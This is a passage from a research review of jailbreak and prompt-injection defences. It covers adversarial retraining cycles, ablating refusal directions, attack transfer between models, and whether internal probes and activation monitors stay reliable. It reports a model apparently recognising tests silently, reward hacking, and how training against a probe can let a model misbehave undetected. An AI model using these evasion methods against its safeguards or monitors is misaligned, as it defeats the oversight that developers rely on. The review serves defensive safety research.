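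The attacker may also have been too weak to find the remaining vulnerabilities. Wang and colleagues first tried an ordinary seven-billion-parameter model as the attacker, and it succeeded on only 8% of requests against the original defender, while reasoning models succeeded on 52% to 78%. A success rate of 7% or 9% therefore doesn't rule out vulnerabilities that a better attacker would exploit.

The first patch affected some kinds of attack more than others. Fiction and role-play accounted for about a quarter of the successful attacks in the first round and less than 5% in the second. Abstract technical language and indirect questions then became the most common strategies, each accounting for more than a fifth of the successes.

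To test more distant relatives, Wang and colleagues used five attack methods that didn't appear in the ten papers. Three never succeeded against the original defender and a fourth succeeded less than 4% of the time, so the defender had little room to improve against these four. The fifth, Simple Adaptive Attack, succeeded 100% of the time at first, 96% after one retraining and 38% after two. By comparison, the success rate of CodeAttack, which one of the ten papers described, fell from 68.5% to zero after one retraining.

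The first round nearly eliminated the attacker's own jailbreaks and a known method but barely affected a held-out attack. The second round reduced the held-out attack considerably, although it hardly changed the result against the trained attacker. Testing only on the attacker's own jailbreaks would have missed both results on the held-out attack. The size of the effect is uncertain, however, because these percentages come from fixed rules, and when a language model did the grading, the original defender had already stopped most of the attacks.

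Average scores on general tests stayed at about 56%, but mathematics scores fell from 75.4% to 68.5% and one of the two coding scores rose by 14 points. These tests don't measure over-refusal.

The researchers also tested the attacker against a model that Sheshadri and colleagues had given latent adversarial training. The attacker succeeded on 39% of requests before its own training, 57% after the first round and 60% after the second. It had trained only against the other defender, so the attacks it learned carried over between models. Simple Adaptive Attack, by contrast, never succeeded against the latently trained model. Training against general disturbances had protected that model from one attack that defeated the circuit-breaker model, but not from most of the attacks that the new attacker found. Retraining the model on those attacks might add protection, although nobody tested this.

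### Repeated retraining of deployed systems

Google and OpenAI have described similar cycles of attack and retraining for systems in public use. Both accounts concern prompt injection, so they are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. But they show how these cycles turn out when the developer has far more computing power and data than most academic researchers.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore hidden instructions to leak private information. The researchers generated the training examples with three automated attack methods. They included attacks through an email tool in training but held out attacks through a calendar tool.

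The first test reused 1,799 prompts that contained attacks built against Gemini 2.0 and involved five tools outside the training data. The success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. The second test ran the three attack methods from scratch against Gemini 2.5. The table gives success rates for attempts to obtain a passport number.

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
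|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam Search | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

The retrained model resisted Beam Search, which looks for effective strings of random tokens, even when the attack came through the held-out tool. TAP and Actor-Critic, which write their attacks in ordinary language, remained much more successful. Against TAP, the protection the model had gained on email almost disappeared on the calendar. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the model's robustness without these adaptive attacks.

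This test used a new tool, but the same three methods had produced the training attacks. TAP thus still worked after the model had been trained on TAP attacks. Shi and colleagues describe any protection against unknown attack methods as "unquantifiable". The comparison also can't isolate the effect of retraining, because Gemini 2.5 was generally more capable than Gemini 2.0. Shi and colleagues suspect that this made the attacks in ordinary language harder to stop.

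Adding a warning not to reveal private information reduced TAP's success rate more than retraining did. With the warning, the attack succeeded on the calendar task 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. But the researchers caution that this defence is probably too closely fitted to their simple test scenarios, and users sometimes do want a model to share private information. They recommend retraining as one layer of protection among several.

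OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the same approach for an agent that operates a web browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent. Before settling on an attack, the attacking model could try it in a simulator and read the agent's reasoning, which outside attackers can't see. The model found a new class of attacks, including strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports.

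OpenAI then retrained the agent on the new attacks, strengthened other safeguards and released the update to all users. It plans to repeat this cycle continually, giving priority to attacks that still succeed. But its account doesn't give success rates from before or after the update, or show how many related attacks each patch stops. OpenAI expects attackers to keep adapting and considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved.

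### Jailbreaks that nobody patched

An old jailbreak that works on a new model may have survived a patch, or the developer may never have trained against it. To tell which, a reader needs a record of what the developer trained on and the attack's success rates before and after that training. The Gemini study provides both for TAP. Outside testers usually have only the new model's answers.

In May 2026, FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems for weaknesses, found that a jailbreak published on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked every time, without any changes, on the later DeepSeek-V4-Pro (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). The newer model had refused every harmful request made directly. The tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

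Struppek and colleagues conclude that any updates to the model's safeguards failed to fix a publicly known weakness. They don't establish whether DeepSeek tried to fix it. If it didn't, the result is strong evidence about the developer's precautions but doesn't show whether a patch would have stopped the jailbreak or its relatives. The model also refused every direct request despite this weakness, so testing direct requests reveals little about whether jailbreaks work.

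Judging by how long each attack took, a patch that stopped only the public jailbreak would have delayed an attacker with similar skills by roughly half an hour. Reusing that jailbreak took about 15 minutes. The researchers also developed two other attacks in about 45 and 150 minutes, and both succeeded 99.6% of the time. Once somebody published the replacement, others could have used it without that delay.

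FAR.AI now also ranks models by the strength of their safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the cost of getting reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks was alarmingly low for two of the four models tested.

For models with public weights, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a patch also doesn't change the copies that people have already downloaded. The developer can retrain the next release, but attackers can keep using an old copy, where the original jailbreak still works and they don't need a relative of it.

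## How long does an internal finding stay useful after training?

Retraining a model may change the activations a jailbreak produces, even though the jailbreak's text stays the same. A refusal direction measured before training may no longer control refusal afterwards, and it may not control refusal in a different model. A developer therefore needs to know how long a finding stays useful, and whether to train on it or keep it as a test or monitor.

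### A stronger refusal direction after latent adversarial training

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compares a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with two retrained versions. One was trained against disturbances to the input vectors, the other against disturbances to the residual stream at the fourth layer. The attacker in training was untargeted, as in the experiments by Casper and colleagues.

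For each model, they paired 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones and subtracted the activations within each pair. They then used singular value decomposition to break these differences into perpendicular directions, called components. The first component accounts for the largest share of the differences, and each later one accounts for the largest share of what remains. In the toy model from the first section, pairing (4, 6) with (1, 2) and (6, 4) with (3, 0) gives the difference (3, 4) both times, so one component accounts for both differences completely.

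Latent training concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although Abbas and colleagues had expected it to spread refusal over more. After latent training, the top two components accounted for about 74% of the variation in the differences, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% in the model trained on disturbed inputs.

They then removed a single refusal direction from every layer and measured how many of 520 harmful requests each model still refused. They also tried directions computed in one model on another. The table gives the percentage of requests refused, so a lower number means a more effective attack.

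| Model under attack | Its own direction | Direction from the original model | Direction from the latently trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4 | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| Trained on disturbed inputs | 38.1 | 24.0 | 13.7 |
| Latently trained | 16.9 | 25.8 | 16.9 |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that latent training made the model more vulnerable to an attack that removes its own direction. Under this attack, the latently trained model refused 16.9% of requests and the input-trained model refused 20.4%, which supports their conclusion, but the gap is small enough to be due to chance. When the same direction is removed from every model, the latently trained one does best or nearly so. For example, the original model refused only 10.8% of requests when the latently trained model's direction was removed from it. So the training seems to have made the model slightly harder to attack while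 giving the attacker a better direction to remove.

The reason the direction is better is less clear. Abbas and colleagues suggest that a single vector captures the concentrated feature more fully. But the first component's share of the variation grew only from 49% to 54%, while the second's grew from 5% to 20%. Removing one direction leaves much of the variation along a second. Removing both components would show whether the second also supports refusal.

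A more concentrated feature mainly helps an attacker who can edit activations, because removing one direction then does more damage. Its effect on text jailbreaks depends on whether text can suppress that direction, which this experiment didn't test. Concentration could also help the defender, who would have fewer directions to monitor or to remove in the next round of training.

The old finding also stayed useful, since the direction from the original model still reduced the latently trained model's refusals to about a quarter of harmful requests. But after DeepRefusal training, the original direction stopped working on a Llama 2 model of the same size, although a recomputed one still worked. A finding may therefore stop being useful sooner when training targets it directly.

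### A new direction after activation consistency training

Shah and colleagues found that ACT, which trains a model to process a jailbreak as it would the plain request, also leaves a single direction that controls refusal. They computed it by comparing two models rather than two kinds of request. At each layer l, they averaged the difference between the activations of the trained and the original model, at the tokens t used in training, and scaled the result to length 1:

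d[l] = average of (h_ACT[l, t] − h_original[l, t]), divided by its length

In the toy model, a jailbreak puts the original model's activation at (1, 2), and ACT moves it back to (4, 6). The difference is (3, 4), so d is (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting five units of d from the trained model's activation undoes the defence. This would fail if ACT had moved each jailbreak in a different direction, because the average direction would then fit none of them well.

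In Qwen3-8B, one unit of the direction had little effect. Adding ten units to the original model made it refuse nearly all jailbreaks, while subtracting ten units from the trained model made it comply with most of them. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed near zero up to five units and reached about 21% at the strongest setting. Other models showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

ACT protected Qwen3-8B completely against the adaptive attacker in the jailbreak test, so a defence can depend on one direction and still withstand strong text attacks. But if a model's weights are public, anyone who has the versions from before and after training can compute the direction by subtraction. To protect against an attack that uses it, a developer would have to start another round of training from the new direction.

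### Moving a finding to another model

Developers regularly replace their models, and a weakness found in one may also exist in the next. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks on inputs can carry over between models but attacks on activations generally can't, because each model arranges its activations in its own way.

In their mathematical example, two networks give identical outputs for every input, but the activations of one are a rotated version of the other's. If the first network's output is w · h, where h is its activation and w is a list of weights, adding a disturbance δ to h changes the output by w · δ. The same δ changes the second network's output by w · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation. An attack on the input affects both networks equally because each converts the input into its own activations.

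For example, rotating the first toy model by a quarter turn changes its refusal direction from (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.6). The shift (−3, −4) lowers the original model's score by 5 but leaves the rotated model's score unchanged. With many dimensions, a random rotation nearly always makes the original shift similarly ineffective. If an activation contains H numbers, the shift that most damages one network affects the other, on average, about √(2/(πH)) times as much. For 4,096 numbers that is 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to hinder the attacker as to help.

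Gupta and colleagues tested whether attacks optimized on one language model work on others. They optimized 80 vectors to make a model answer harmful requests, then inserted the vectors before the input of other models. The eight models fell into three groups, with activations of the same length within each group. The vectors mostly failed on independently developed models, but they were also unreliable on the models they were optimized for.

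Their own test of text attacks used models that accept both text and images, but with text-only inputs. They optimized suffixes on two models at a time and tried them on 14 others. The same suffix could succeed every time on one model and never on another. There was some sign that suffixes transferred better between models built on the same language model. A developer therefore can't assume that a text attack will transfer, although some do.

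Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on three ordinary datasets and saved copies along the way. Attacks on the activations transferred consistently between these copies, unlike between unrelated models, and often with no loss of success. The average cosine similarity between the activations of any two copies was above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models. This similarity may explain why the original refusal direction still worked after latent training in the experiment by Abbas and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned for at most 800 steps and didn't target a particular direction, so longer or more targeted training could still make a finding obsolete.

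### When models share jailbreaks

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied how text jailbreaks transfer on a much larger scale. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers to each resulting prompt from each of 20 open models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They measured a jailbreak's strength as the grader's average score across the ten answers. They counted a jailbreak as successful on the target model if its best answer there scored at least half the maximum.

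They measured the similarity of two models with 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in each model, then calculated how far the two sets of neighbour relations overlapped:

similarity = relations found in both models / relations found in either model

Across 380 pairings of models, an attack's strength on one model better predicted its success on the other when the two models were more similar. Transfer was never weak between highly similar models, though it was sometimes strong between dissimilar ones. The relationship between similarity and transfer was clearer among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

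Similar models often share training data or a developer, which could explain the correlation. Angell and colleagues therefore made models more similar on purpose, by training a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers to harmless requests, mixed with the student's own refusals of harmful ones. With Gemma-2-27B as the teacher and Qwen-2.5-14B as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that worked on the student then succeeded more often on the teacher, and the same happened with two other pairs. This is good evidence that making models more alike increases transfer, but the training also changed the student's answers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the activations.

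The study of shared representations and the study by Gupta and colleagues measured different things, which is why their findings seem to conflict. Rotating every activation in the toy model changes the refusal direction, so a fixed shift no longer works. Requests that were close together stay close, though, so the measure used by Angell and colleagues would still be 1. Two models can therefore organize requests similarly and be vulnerable to the same text without having the same refusal direction.

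For a newly discovered attack family, a developer can therefore reuse the jailbreak texts and the procedure for finding the weakness, but should recompute the direction in each independently trained model. Measuring models' similarity on harmless prompts could also help predict which ones the family threatens. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (ICLR 2026) reports that persona jailbreaks transfer between models far more often than cipher jailbreaks. Cipher jailbreaks seem to exploit quirks of individual models, so a developer who trains one model against them may learn little about the next model.

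Angell and colleagues go further. They argue that an attacker can always build a similar model to prepare jailbreaks on, and that developers should therefore put more effort into separate classifiers than into safeguards in the model's weights. Their experiments support the first claim better than the second, because they didn't compare the two kinds of defence.

### Training on a finding or keeping it in reserve

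A developer who trains on a finding may remove the weakness, but can no longer use that finding as an independent test. Using the finding only for monitoring leaves the weakness in the model but may catch attempts to exploit it.

A further objection to using a monitor's score in training is that this can disable the monitor without correcting the behaviour. Suppose a model's activations contain two numbers, and it behaves badly whenever their sum is above 4. The monitor is a probe that reads only the first number. Before training, bad behaviour produces (6, 0), which the probe detects. If training penalizes a high probe score, the model can change to (0, 0) and stop misbehaving, or to (0, 6) and misbehave undetected. Both changes reduce the penalty to zero.

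Some AI safety researchers call the use of interpretability in training "the most forbidden technique" for this reason. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* replies that this is a normal area of safety research. Its author argues that researchers need to study the technique to find out whether using it on the most capable models would do more good than harm, and doesn't claim that it would. The author also expects it to be very hard to add to leading companies' training systems. That would leave time for research before anyone applies the technique widely, but it isn't evidence about whether the technique is safe.

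*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* accepts the objection to straightforward use on language models but defends the research. Its author argues that the human brain does something similar. People feel rewarded when they merely believe that a distant friend is happy, so the reward must respond to something inside the brain's model of the world. The comparison shows that such a system can exist, but not how to build a safe one.

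The objection applies less to ReFAT and latent adversarial training, which disturb the activations but score the model on its answers, so the model gains nothing by hiding from a probe. It applies more to ACT and circuit breakers, which train directly on activations, though their developers can check the result independently by grading the model's answers to jailbreaks. A deceptive model is harder to check, because its answers may look good and the internal signal may be the only evidence that something is wrong.

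Training can remove one internal signal and leave another. Brugere and colleagues designed INSEP, a defence against ablation, to hide the refusal direction from attackers. A monitor that relied on that direction would have failed too, although the model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Choosing what a model learns

Interpretability can also help developers change the training signal before a model develops a bad habit. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) look for concepts that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones in a training set. They found that training on Dolci, a widely used preference dataset, made a model less robust to jailbreaks. A developer who finds such a problem in the data can correct it there instead of patching each resulting jailbreak.

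They compare four ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted concept. A developer can remove the examples that teach it, ask for the concept openly in the training prompts so that the model doesn't make it a general habit, add it to the activations during training, or subtract its score from the reward:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · s(x, y)

Here r is the original reward for answer y to prompt x, s is the concept's score, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The score can come from a probe, so this is training against a detector.

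To test the methods, Bhalla and colleagues planted five traits, such as overconfidence and excessive cheerfulness, in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model by altering 5% of the training data. All four methods reduced the traits, although filtering individual tokens was less reliable for broad ones. They judged success by the model's answers, so merely hiding a trait from the detector wouldn't have counted. This shows that using a detector in training doesn't always lead to evasion. However, the training used fixed pairs of answers, which gave the model less opportunity to discover evasive answers than reinforcement learning would.

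Even a successful internal change may not produce the safety benefit researchers expect. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) tested whether making a model less sycophantic would also make it refuse more harmful requests. The researchers found a feature associated with sycophancy and added it to the activations while fine-tuning three Qwen models on sycophantic answers. Because the added feature already pushed the model towards those answers, fine-tuning did not have to change the weights as much to produce them. After the researchers stopped adding the feature, the largest model's sycophancy rate was 62.0% lower than after ordinary fine-tuning.

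One model's refusal rate for direct harmful requests rose by only 2.1% in relative terms, and the smallest model's rate fell. Random directions could match the gains in refusal. The results were better when the user pressed the model to comply. Ordinary sycophantic training had weakened refusal in that situation, and the largest model recovered about 95% of the loss, but only at a checkpoint that the researchers had selected. So a developer who changes the intended feature may still need to test separately whether the model resists jailbreaks.

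### How reliable are internal monitors?

Researchers already use internal findings to test and monitor models without training on them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. One model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. The tool revealed cases in which Claude apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Because the tool is trained to reconstruct activations accurately, not to describe them truthfully, the researchers checked these cases with other methods.

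Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that look for an internal signal of reward hacking while a model runs. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, says the probes are efficient enough to use at scale.

Such monitors matter more as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore made monitoring activations a more urgent priority. Tools that translate activations into text are now the basis of monitors the company uses in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns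 that many monitoring techniques are new, their limits are poorly understood, and some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

A monitor adds the most protection when it fails on different attacks than the model does. Suppose 10% of jailbreak attempts get past the model's refusals and a monitor misses 20% of harmful requests. If the failures are independent, 2% of attempts get past both. But if refusal and the monitor depend on the same direction, a jailbreak that lowers the score along that direction can defeat both, and close to 10% of attempts could get through. A monitor that reads perceived harmfulness may do better against DAN, which left that signal intact in *HARC*'s tests, than against PAIR, which weakened it.
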